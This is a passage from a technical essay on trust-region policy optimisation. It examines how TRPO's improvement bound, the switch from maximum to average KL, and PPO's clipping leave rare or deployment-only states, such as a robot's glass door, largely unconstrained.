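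Suppose an algorithm picks the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. At the old policy, the KL is zero and the right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$, so the maximum is at least $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. The new policy's return is at least as large as this maximum, so it is at least as large as the old policy's return. If the algorithm repeats this step, the return never decreases. The argument assumes exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues left out estimation error for simplicity and referred to Kakade and Langford, who had included it.

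Researchers still build on the theorem. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same inequality and the same constant to study language-model agents that lose accuracy when pruned or compressed after training.

### Why the error grows as the square

The main proof compares two robots that start together and share their random numbers. The first follows the old policy and the second follows the new one. At the junction where the old policy chooses the corridor with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8, both robots use the same number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first robot takes the corridor if $u < 0.5$, and the second takes it if $u < 0.8$. Each robot still chooses the corridor with the probability its own policy gives, but the two choose differently only if $u$ falls between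 0.5 and 0.8. This happens with probability 0.3, which is the total variation between the two policies at the junction.

Any two distributions allow such a pairing, called a *coupling*. If the total variation is at most $\alpha$ in every state, two robots in the same state disagree with probability at most $\alpha$. The chance that they disagree at least once before step $t$ is then at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$.

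As long as the robots choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, so it makes no difference whose visitation distribution one uses. The surrogate can be wrong at step $t$ only if the robots chose different actions at an earlier step.

Even then the error is limited, because $\bar A(s)$ is itself small. The old policy's own average advantage is zero in every state, so $\bar A(s)$ can differ from zero only through choices on which the two policies disagree. This gives $|\bar A(s)| \le 2\alpha\epsilon$. The values of $\bar A$ in the states of the two robots differ by at most twice that amount, so the expected error at step $t$ is at most $4\alpha\epsilon\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. Summing over time gives

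$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 4\alpha\epsilon\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big) = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

One factor of $\alpha$ comes from the earlier disagreement and the other from the disagreement at step $t$. The fast robot is an example. The surrogate's gain of 0.1 for each fast stretch is correct if the robot drives slowly in the other place. The error of $5.2\alpha^2$ comes entirely from trips on which the robot drives fast in both places, which have probability $\alpha^2$. On those trips the surrogate's gain is 0.2, but the return falls by 5.

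*Muesli* (2021) derives the same constant in fewer steps. If the total variation is at most $\alpha$ in every state, the summed absolute difference between the two visitation distributions is at most $2\alpha\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying this by the largest possible $|\bar A(s)|$, which is $2\alpha\epsilon$, and by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the identity gives $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how far a changed policy can drift into new states, and the other reflects how many steps it then has to collect different rewards.

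### The maximum is an assumption

Theorem 1 bounds the new policy's return in terms of the largest policy change in any state. It doesn't guarantee that this change will be small. If the policy changes a lot in some state, the theorem still holds, but the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

The natural-gradient step from the three-state example shows how weak the guarantee is. The step raised the probability of stopping at the glass door from 0.50 to 0.98, with a KL of 1.33 nats. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant $C$ is $39{,}600\epsilon$, so the penalty is about $52{,}700\epsilon$. But the performance-difference identity implies that no policy change can lower the return by more than $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 100\epsilon$. The theorem therefore gives no useful information about this step and doesn't rule it out.

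Suppose an algorithm enforced the assumption by keeping the KL below 0.01 in each of the three states (the plain corridor A, the corridor with a window B, and the glass door U). No logit could then move by more than 0.283. The best permitted steps move B's logit by 0.283 and leave U's anywhere between 0 and 0.283, so the probability of stopping at the door lies between 0.50 and 0.57. The predicted gain drops from 0.0100 to 0.0071. This limit would work for the door, but only because somebody has included the door among the algorithm's states and specified what the robot observes there. Schulman and colleagues assume in their theory that the policy "can be evaluated at all states", but they drop this assumption in the practical algorithm.

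Even this strict version penalises only the largest KL, so the policy can change as much in a state that adds nothing to the predicted gain as it does in the most-changed visited state, without increasing the penalty.

### Which states the proof needs

The proof follows two robots through the training environment, and it uses the bounds on disagreement and on $\bar A(s)$ only in states that at least one of them can reach. The maxima in $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ could therefore leave out every state that neither policy can reach without changing the proof. For the natural-gradient step, the maximum would then cover only A and B, where the largest total variation is 0.10. The improvement guarantee doesn't depend on what the robot would do at a glass door, because the building has none.

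A state can't be left out of the maximum just because the *old* policy can't reach it. Suppose the old policy never takes the lift, while the new policy takes it once in a hundred times and then presses the emergency stop. The inside of the lift has zero weight under $\rho_{\text{old}}$, so the surrogate doesn't include what the new policy does there, but the lost parcels still lower the true return. The theorem's maximum must include the lift, which makes $\alpha$ close to 1, so the theorem rightly doesn't guarantee an improvement. A maximum over only the states in the old policy's data would miss the large policy change in the lift.

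Deployment-only states are the ones that neither policy can reach in training. The theorem as printed takes a maximum over a set of states. If that set includes deployment-only states, the theorem is weaker than it needs to be, because its conclusion holds without them.

### Equal returns, different behaviour

The theorem's conclusion is about $J$, the expected return in the training environment. Two policies can have the same $J$ and still act in opposite ways in a state that occurs only in deployment.

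Suppose two robot policies choose identically in every state of the training building, where a delivery takes five steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both have a return of $0.9^5 = 0.59$. They differ in only one state, a shut glass door, which the training building doesn't have. The careful policy always stops at the door, and the careless policy always drives on.

The hospital has a glass door two steps along the route. The careful robot stops, the door opens, and the delivery takes six steps in all. The careless robot hits the glass after two steps, receives a reward of −1, and its trip ends.

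| Policy | Return in the training building | Return in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.59 | $0.9^6 = 0.53$ |
| Careless | 0.59 | $-0.9^2 = -0.81$ |

The careful and careless policies have exactly the same return in the training building, by the performance-difference identity. They agree in every state with positive weight, so $\bar A(s) = 0$ in those states, and the door has zero weight. An update from the careful policy to the careless one would therefore satisfy the guarantee that the return never decreases.

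The guarantee holds whether an update leaves behaviour at the door unchanged or reverses it, though this doesn't make a reversal likely.

The same fact appears in other parts of decision theory. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats policies as equivalent if they differ only at combinations of state and time that they can't reach, and searches for the best policy among one representative of each group. Similarly, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that changing the reward on transitions that can't occur leaves the return of every possible trip unchanged. If the building contained no glass, an engineer could therefore add a penalty of −1 or −1,000 for hitting glass without affecting the training return.

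Rare states affect the return only in proportion to their weight. The shut fire door has a weight of 0.000081. If a new policy loses one parcel's worth of value there each time, so that $\bar A = -1$, the return falls by $0.000081/0.1 = 0.00081$. An update that ruins behaviour at the fire door but gains 0.001 elsewhere still raises the overall return, so the theorem could in principle certify it as an improvement.

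Kakade and Langford objected to the return for this reason, calling it "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", though their concern was that learning there would stall. They proposed starting the robot in states drawn from a more uniform distribution and applying their improvement guarantee to the return measured from those starts. That gives the fire door more weight, if someone can place the robot in front of it. They conceded that an update can't always improve both this return and the original one. A state outside the training environment still has no weight, because the robot can't start a trip there.

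### How small a step the theorem allows

The guarantee also has a practical weakness, which is the size of $C$. For $\gamma = 0.99$,

$$C = \frac{4\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon = 39{,}600\,\epsilon.$$

To see what this allows, consider the most favourable update possible. The predicted gain is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ times an average of $\bar A(s)$, which is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$, so the gain is at most $200\alpha\epsilon$. Pinsker's inequality in its tighter form, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in restating TRPO's bound, gives $\alpha \le \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the maximum KL. The gain can exceed the penalty only if

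$$200\,\epsilon\sqrt{D/2} > 39{,}600\,\epsilon D, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D < \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{8\gamma^2} \approx 1.3\times10^{-5}.$$

Schulman and colleagues set their KL limit at 0.01, which is nearly 800 times $1.3\times10^{-5}$. In a two-way choice, a KL of 0.01 allows a shift from 50–50 to about 57–43, while the smaller value allows a shift to about 50.25–49.75.

This best case assumes the largest possible advantage in every visited state, and a real update has a smaller predicted gain. If that gain is a tenth of the maximum, the permitted KL shrinks by a factor of a hundred, to about $1.3\times10^{-7}$.

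The result also depends strongly on the discount factor:

| $\gamma$ | $C$ | Largest maximum KL at which a guaranteed gain is possible | TRPO's 0.01 divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $360\epsilon$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | $39{,}600\epsilon$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | 780 |
| 0.995 | $159{,}200\epsilon$ | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | 3,200 |
| 0.999 | $3{,}996{,}000\epsilon$ | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | 80,000 |

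The KL limit that the guarantee allows is small partly because some steps in the derivation are loose. Keeping the denominator $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ from the coupling proof makes a guaranteed gain possible for $\alpha$ up to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or 0.0101 at $\gamma = 0.99$. By the tighter Pinsker inequality, a maximum KL of 0.0002 is enough to keep $\alpha$ below this value. That is about 16 times what the printed bound allows, but a KL limit of 0.01 is still about 50 times larger.

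The rest comes from the worst case the proof allows for, in which one disagreement takes the robot off its usual route for good. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, observe that bounds of this type fall to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though TRPO and its relatives perform best with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or 0.995. They replace a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a coefficient that measures how quickly the effect of a disturbance dies out. If the robot is back in the same corridor a few steps after any detour, the coefficient and the penalty both stay moderate. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that when $\gamma = 1$, as is usual for language models, TRPO's original bound permits only the old policy, though they add that other ways of choosing a limit may still be useful.

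The constant is also hard to estimate because it contains $\epsilon$, the largest advantage in any state, which may occur in a state that no batch has included. *Align and Filter* (2026) describes a closely related maximum as challenging to evaluate. If the robot has never encountered the shut fire door, its estimate of $\epsilon$ may be ten times too small, which makes the penalty ten times too small as well.

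In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues wrote that with the coefficient from the theory "the step sizes would be very small", and later called the steps prohibitively small. They therefore replaced the penalty with the fixed limit of 0.01. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues add that a single penalty coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem.

With a KL limit of 0.01, the simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, which is good evidence that steps far larger than the theorem permits can work. But that evidence is experimental and covers only those tasks. For steps that large, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, even in the training environment. The method also departed from the theorem by applying the limit to the average KL over sampled states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later partly justified this use of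 the average with a bound of its own.

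## What is lost when the maximum over states becomes an average over samples?

TRPO's theorem penalises the largest policy change in any state, but the algorithm limits the mean change over the states in one batch. Schulman and colleagues replaced the maximum with this mean in several steps, most of which reduce the number of states the limit covers. A later theorem shows that limiting the average change can still limit any fall in return, although it constrains behaviour in any particular rare state much less.

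### From every state to one batch

Schulman and colleagues replace the theorem's penalty with a fixed limit, which at first requires the KL to be at most $\delta$ in every state. They call this problem impractical because it has one constraint per state, so they instead limit the average KL over the old policy's visitation distribution, which they describe as a "heuristic approximation". A state that occurs only in deployment has zero weight in this average, so the limit would no longer cover it even with unlimited data.

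The algorithm can't compute this average exactly, so it takes the mean over the states in its batch. In each state it compares the two policies' full action distributions, so the estimate covers every action, including those the robot didn't take, but only in the sampled states. The batches held 50,000 simulated steps for a swimming robot and a million each for a hopping and a walking robot. A variant called vine restarts the simulator from selected states to try several actions there. It used at most 2,500 value estimates per batch on these tasks, so it had far fewer states to average over.

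The batch mean also weights states differently from the discounted visitation distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that distribution gives the 900th step of a trip about a ten-thousandth of the weight of the first, while the batch mean counts the two equally. Whether a state enters the batch depends on its undiscounted frequency.

TRPO steps in the direction of the natural gradient $F^{-1}g$. Storing and inverting the Fisher matrix $F$ of a large network would take too much memory and computation, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of the matrix with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found that about ten products per update were enough. On the full batch, these products would take more than 90% of the computing time, so they propose computing them on 10% of the data. They argue that this subset is enough because the matrix serves only as a measure of distance.

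The last step is a line search. The algorithm starts with the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows and shortens it until the surrogate objective improves and the exact mean KL is at most $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance. The line search uses the same batch as the rest of the update, so it corrects approximation errors but doesn't check any additional states.

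### How much can one state change?

In their paper on trust region masking, Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average KL bounds the maximum KL. Their average is the expected KL summed over all token positions in a response, which is at least as large as the mean per token. The proof uses a context (a prompt plus the tokens so far) that occurs with probability $p$. The KL is 1 in this context and 0 in all others, so the maximum is 1 and the average is $p$. As $p$ approaches zero, the average does too, while the maximum remains 1.

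This example only rules out functions that shrink to zero along with the average, since a constant bound of 1 would cover it. To rule out the others, suppose the KL in the context is $K$ and the context's probability is $0.01/K$. The average is then 0.01 for every $K$, but the maximum can be arbitrarily large because KL has no upper limit.

The same arithmetic gives the most that a single state can change. If a state has a share $p$ of the visits, its contribution to the average is $p$ times its KL, so

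$$\mathrm{KL}_s \le \frac{\delta}{p}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, if the policy changes in only one state, it can change by 0.12 nats at the junction (weight 0.081), which allows a shift from 50–50 to about 73–27. At the shut fire door (weight 0.000081), it can change by 123 nats, which allows an action's probability to fall from one half to about $10^{-108}$.

Suppose the robot stops at a shut door 99% of the time, and an update makes it drive on 99% of the time. The KL of this reversal is

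$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.98\ln 99 \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}.$$

At $\delta = 0.01$, an update could reverse this preference in states that make up $0.01/4.5 = 0.22\%$ of all visits. A stronger preference isn't much better protected, because the cost of a reversal grows only with the logarithm of the odds:

| Old preference | KL of a full reversal (nats) | Share of visits that $\delta = 0.01$ lets an update reverse | States in a batch of 50,000 |
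|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 1.76 | 0.57% | 284 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.50 | 0.22% | 111 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 6.89 | 0.15% | 72 |
| 99.9999 to 0.0001 | 13.8 | 0.07% | 36 |

Partial changes can add even less to the average KL, depending on which policy comes first in the KL. Suppose the old policy took an action once in a million times, and the new one takes it half the time. With the old policy first, as in TRPO, the KL for that state is 0.69 nats, and an update could make this change in 1.4% of visits. With the new policy first, the KL is 6.2 nats, and an update could make the change in only 0.16% of visits. TRPO's order mainly penalises the new policy for dropping actions that the old policy used, so it adds only a small penalty when the new policy starts taking actions that the old one almost never took.

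Capping the average KL at $\delta$ still limits how common large changes can be. The share of visits with a KL of $k$ or more can't exceed $\delta/k$, so at $\delta = 0.01$ no more than 1% of visits can have a KL of 1 nat or more. A robot that behaved well on nearly every trip will therefore make similar choices on most visits after one update.

Each of these figures is the largest change that the limit allows in a rare state. An update could reach it only by leaving the policy unchanged in almost every other state, and the limit does not make that likely. Still, a mean KL of 0.01 allows the policy to reverse completely in a rare state.

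### States that the batch misses

The bound $\delta/p$ assumes that the algorithm knows the true average. With a finite batch, a rare state may not contribute to the estimate at all. A state with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ is missing from 50,000 independent samples with probability

$$(1-10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%.$$

The probability that a random tenth of them does not include it is $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. The table shows the same calculation for the batch sizes that Schulman and colleagues used with the simpler sampling method, which keeps every state of every trip.

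| Task | States in the batch | State missing from the batch | State missing from a 10% subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 50,000 | 61% | 95% |
| Atari video games | 100,000 | 37% | 90% |
| Hopping or walking robot | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

Real batches miss rare states more often than this, because successive states of a trip aren't independent. If a robot that meets the shut fire door waits in front of it for 100 steps, those 100 states come from a single encounter. If such states still make up $10^{-5}$ of all steps, a batch of 50,000 steps contains 0.005 encounters on average, and 99.5% of such batches contain none. Even with a million steps, about 90% of batches contain none.

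The limit also does little to protect a state that appears only once in the batch. Such a state has a weight of $1/N$ in the mean over $N$ states, so the limit allows a KL of up to $\delta N$ there, which is 500 nats in a batch of 50,000. The robot would have to meet the fire door more than 111 times in that batch before the limit alone ruled out reversing a 99-to-1 preference.

The batch mean can also underestimate the true average, because the algorithm uses the same states to choose the step and to measure its KL. The step can have a higher KL on newly sampled states, for the same reason that a model usually fits its training data better than new data. The effect matters most for language models, where nearly all newly sampled states are absent from the original batch. A second batch not used in the update would give an unbiased estimate of the average, though a state with a weight of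 $10^{-5}$ would still contribute very little to it.

### What the line search can correct

The three-state robot from the natural-gradient example shows which errors a line search can correct. Suppose the 10% subsample contains the plain corridor A but misses B, the corridor with a small window. The Fisher matrix then has a zero entry for the glass parameter, but the gradient, computed from the whole batch, still has a component along that parameter. With damping of 0.001, the proposed step is $\Delta = (0.283, 7.1)$. It moves the logit by 0.28 in A, by 0.99 in B and by 7.1 in U, the hospital's glass door.

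If half the batch consists of B, the mean KL over the whole batch is 0.064, and the line search rejects the step. Halving the step twice brings the mean down to 0.004. U's logit then moves by 1.8 instead of 7.1, and the probability of stopping at the glass door rises from 0.50 to 0.86. A random subsample would practically never miss B in this case, so the calculation only illustrates how the check works. The line search reduces the change in U only because U shares a parameter with B.

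Now suppose B makes up only ten of the 50,000 states in the batch. A random subsample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. The proposed step is the same as before, but its mean KL over the batch is 0.00999. The line search accepts it at once, and the probability of stopping at the glass door rises to 0.999.

In this second case, the large change in U comes from limiting an average in which B hardly counts and U doesn't count at all. Subsampling isn't the cause. A Fisher matrix computed from the whole batch gives almost the same step, because ten states in 50,000 add far less to the matrix than the damping does. This fits Schulman and colleagues' view that a tenth of the data is enough for the matrix.

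### Why a limit on the average can protect the return

Two years after TRPO, Joshua Achiam and colleagues gave the average a theoretical justification in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their starting point is a lemma about how far the visitation distribution can move:

$$\sum_s\big|\rho_{\text{new}}(s)-\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\,\mathrm{TV}_s,$$

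where $\mathrm{TV}_s$ is the total variation between the two policies in state $s$. The right-hand side contains only an average over states that the *old* policy visits.

The paper proves the lemma with matrices, but the argument with two robots that share their random numbers gives the same result. When the robots first choose different actions, both are in a state that the old policy has reached. The chance that they separate at step $t$ is therefore at most the average TV over the states the old policy visits at that step. In the worst case, they never occupy the same state at the same time again. Adding up the discounted time after each possible separation under this assumption gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The 2 appears because weight that moves from one state to another is counted in both.

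When a new policy starts to use the lift, its behaviour inside the lift adds nothing to the average, because the old policy never goes there. The average is still enough here, because the robot can only get in by choosing the lift in the lobby. The old policy does visit the lobby, so the lemma's average includes that choice.

Combined with the performance-difference identity, the lemma gives the bound

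$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\Big[\bar A(s)-\frac{2\gamma\bar\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_s\Big], \qquad \bar\epsilon=\max_s|\bar A(s)|.$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the average TV by $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the average KL. Achiam and colleagues put the new policy first in the KL, while TRPO puts the old policy first, but the inequality holds for either order.

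One maximum remains, because $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. If the robot presses the emergency stop in the lift, $\bar\epsilon$ has to be large enough to account for the loss, even though no batch from the old policy includes the inside of the lift. So the bound averages the amount of policy change over states, but still uses a maximum for the harm that a change can do. As in TRPO's theorem, this maximum can leave out states that neither policy can reach in training.

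At the usual settings, the lemma's bound is too loose to be informative. For $\delta = 0.01$ the average TV is at most 0.071, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 198. The lemma therefore allows the visitation distribution to shift by 14, but the largest possible shift is 2, which occurs when the two policies visit no states in common. The bound falls below 2 only if the average KL is less than about 0.0002.

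The resulting guarantee for a trust-region step is just as loose. Achiam and colleagues prove that the return falls by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is $1{,}400\,\bar\epsilon$ at these settings. The performance-difference identity alone already shows that the fall can't exceed $100\,\bar\epsilon$. The guarantee adds something only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. Even at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$ it gives $12.7\,\bar\epsilon$, where the identity gives $10\,\bar\epsilon$.

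Achiam and colleagues also tested the approach on simulated robots that had to earn reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit, for example by staying inside a safe strip. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, where the lemma allows a shift of 28, their algorithm kept the cost close to the limit in every environment. The average therefore works far better in practice than the lemma guarantees. The cost in these tests was an expected total over training trips, so an accident in a rare state counted only in proportion to how often it happened.

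In *An Analytical Update Rule for General Policy Optimization*, Li, Clavette and He (2021) point out that the maximum KL can be extremely large even if two policies are very close in most states, and that TRPO loses its guarantee of steady improvement when it switches to the average. They bound the surrogate's error by the average KL times $\gamma^2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^4$, where $\epsilon$ is again the largest advantage of any action. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this constant is about 98 million $\epsilon$, or 2,475 times TRPO's $C$. Their bound is therefore tighter than TRPO's only if the maximum KL is more than 2,475 times the average, although they describe it as tighter than earlier bounds.

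An update derived from this bound multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the exponent is at most about one millionth in size. If the rule were applied exactly in every state, no action's probability would change by more than about two parts in a million, even in states that training never visits. But the rule assumes a separate, exact calculation in each state. A network trained to imitate it on sampled states would have no such limit in other states.

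These bounds share the weakness that Dai and Gluzman observed as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) notes that the bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* becomes trivial when the goal is the long-run average reward, and derives a replacement that depends, roughly, on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

For language models, where $\gamma = 1$ and responses are finite, a much simpler argument uses only two facts, both included in Li and colleagues' masking paper. The first is that the average KL, summed over token positions, equals the KL between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if this sum is 0.01, the probability of any kind of response to the training prompts changes by at most $\sqrt{0.005} = 0.071$. If returns lie between 0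 and 1, the expected return also changes by at most this amount. This guarantee is useful, but it requires a limit on the sum. A mean of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 10 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound of 2.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

The guarantee also shows why limiting the average change works for the return but leaves behaviour in rare states almost unconstrained. Behaviour in a context that occurs once in 100,000 responses can change completely without altering the probability of any outcome by more than 0.00001. At the robot's fire door, where even losing a parcel each time barely lowers the training return, reversing a 99-to-1 preference uses only 0.00036 of the 0.01 allowance. That is appropriate for someone who cares only about the training return, since a strict limit at the door would slow learning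 elsewhere for almost no benefit, but it is far too lenient for someone who cares about what the robot does when it meets the door.

### The cart-pole comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared the two limits in one experiment on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. One version of TRPO limited the maximum KL and the other limited the average. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, which they attributed to its stricter limit. They concluded that the average has a similar effect to the maximum used in the theory.

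The comparison supports this conclusion for learning speed and return on cart-pole, an easy task. It did not cover the other problems because the maximum was too hard to compute for them. The learning curves are averages of five runs. The experiment measured total reward, not how much the policy changed in rare states or in states that training didn't visit.

The experiment also tested the average limit on a kind of policy for which it was least likely to fail. The policy was linear and had six parameters, whereas the hopping robot's network had 4,806. Suppose that the cart's action varies around a linear function of its state, with a fixed spread. Any change that an update makes to this function is also linear in the state, so it can't be small over a varied batch and then suddenly become large nearby. In a state $r$ standard deviations from the batch's average state, in any direction, the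 KL is at most $1+r^2$ times the average KL over the batch. If that average is 0.01 nats, the KL is at most 0.1 nats at three standard deviations. Deep networks have no such general bound, and the maximum KL can be far larger than the average even close to the data.

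## Do PPO's clipping and the KL penalty for language models reach further?

TRPO measures the average KL over its batch and rejects a step that exceeds the limit. PPO drops this check and instead discourages large policy changes by clipping its objective. Some recipes for language models also add a KL penalty that pulls the model back toward the one training started from. This penalty discourages the policy from drifting far over hundreds of updates, which TRPO and PPO don't address. But clipping and the penalty both apply to sampled actions, so neither adds a term for states that training never reaches.

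### What clipping does

For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and then maximises the batch average of a clipped term:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}, \qquad \min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

$A$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

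At the robot's junction, the corridor has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.12. If the robot took the corridor, the term grows with the ratio until $r = 1.2$, where the corridor's probability is 0.60. Above that the term is constant, so the sample no longer contributes a gradient. If the robot took the lift (advantage −0.12), the sample stops contributing at $r = 0.8$, where the lift's probability is 0.40 and the corridor's is again 0.60. The KL there is 0.020 nats, twice the limit TRPO used.

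Clipping does not force the update to stop at the edge of the range. The terms are flat beyond it, so a 99–1 split scores as well on these samples as a 60–40 split. If other samples push the shared parameters in the same direction, the ratio keeps growing. Clipping also leaves the gradient intact when a ratio has moved the wrong way, for example when a bad action has become more likely. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed this feature (the "min" in the formula) in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, the algorithm performed extremely badly.

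Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, because the new policy starts as a copy of the old one and every ratio is 1. *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that the slope of the surrogate then determines how far the policy moves, and that this step can take the ratios arbitrarily far outside the clipping range.

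In the three-state robot example, the batch contains A, the plain corridor, and B, the corridor with a small window, but not U, the hospital's glass door. In A, stopping and driving on both have an advantage of zero. In B, stopping has an advantage of +0.1 and driving on has −0.1. Clipping stops the samples from B contributing to the gradient once the probability of stopping there reaches 0.60. How much the policy has changed at U by then depends on how far the optimiser has moved each parameter. Plain gradient ascent moves the first parameter ten times as far as the second. Adam, the optimiser in the standard PPO code, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so it moves both about equally. In the last row, the share of glass is recorded in tenths, so the two gradients are equal from the start.

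| How the parameters move | P(stop) in A | in B | in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Adam | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Either, with glass in tenths | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The clipping is the same in all three rows. It does not constrain U, where the change is small in the first row and large in the third.

The table also shows that clipping can fail to limit changes even in a state the robot visits. The robot's behaviour in A changes by up to ten percentage points, but the advantage there is zero, so the clipped term is zero whatever the ratio. TRPO would count this change in its average. The same problem can occur with language models. Many recent methods generate a group of responses to each prompt and use each response's reward minus the group's average as its advantage. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and clipping has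 no effect on that prompt, but updates from other prompts can still change the model's behaviour on it.

### Does clipping hold on visited states?

Ilyas and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk and, every 25 updates, recorded the largest ratio, the mean KL and the maximum KL over the states and actions of the training step. The largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the clipping range. The mean KL stayed under control in the full PPO code, but not in a version with only the core algorithm. The full code also rescales rewards, lowers the learning rate over time, initialises the network in a special way and clips the value estimates, so some of these extras must have kept the KL down. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, that such code-level details greatly affect how trained agents behave.

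In the same experiment, TRPO's mean KL stayed close to the limit on new trajectories that the algorithm hadn't used for the update, so on this task the batch average was a fair estimate of the true average. But the maximum KL over the sampled states was several orders of magnitude above the limit on the mean. The gap between average and maximum therefore occurs in ordinary training, even among states in the batch.

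Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2. They explain that if a sample's ratio is already outside the clipping range and the gradient of the whole objective still points in a direction that moves it outward, a small enough step will push it further out. Over a million samples, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Similar samples have similar gradients, so updates from other samples can keep moving the ratio of a sample that no longer contributes to the gradient. Momentum in the optimiser has the same effect.

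Keeping the sampled action's ratio within the clipping range doesn't limit the KL when there are three or more actions. Suppose the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.5 and the lift and stairs with probability 0.25 each, and in the sample it took the corridor. A new policy that keeps the corridor at 0.5, raises the lift to 0.5 and never takes the stairs has a ratio of 1 on this sample, but the KL is infinite. If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL could not exceed $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats, but PPO only computes the ratio for the action the robot took.

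Researchers disagree about how much clipping matters. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that PPO's performance depends heavily on implementation details other than clipping, while Wang and colleagues hold that clipping restrains the policy substantially even though it can't bound it. Both can be right, because clipping flattens the objective for some samples and so removes part of the push on the policy. Wang and colleagues propose reversing the slope outside the clipping range, so that a sample pulls its ratio back, and using the KL divergence in the sampled state to decide when to apply this restraint. They report faster learning and better final performance. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that many studies have found that ratio clipping fails to enforce a trust region, and that others have stabilised PPO by adapting the learning rate to the measured divergence. All of these remedies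 still depend on sampled states.

### One token as an estimate

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the ratio of a single token a poor guide. Qi and colleagues start from the identity

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r-1|\,\big].$$

PPO compares $|r-1|$ for one sampled token with $\varepsilon$, and half of $|r-1|$ is a one-sample estimate of the total variation.

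Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, just inside the range, so clipping doesn't apply. Yet the total variation is 0.19 and the KL is at least 0.18 nats, 18 times TRPO's limit. Half of the total variation comes from the other tokens, whose combined probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, but the old policy samples one of them only one time in a hundred. If a token's probability instead rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, far outside the range, although less than one percent of the probability has moved.

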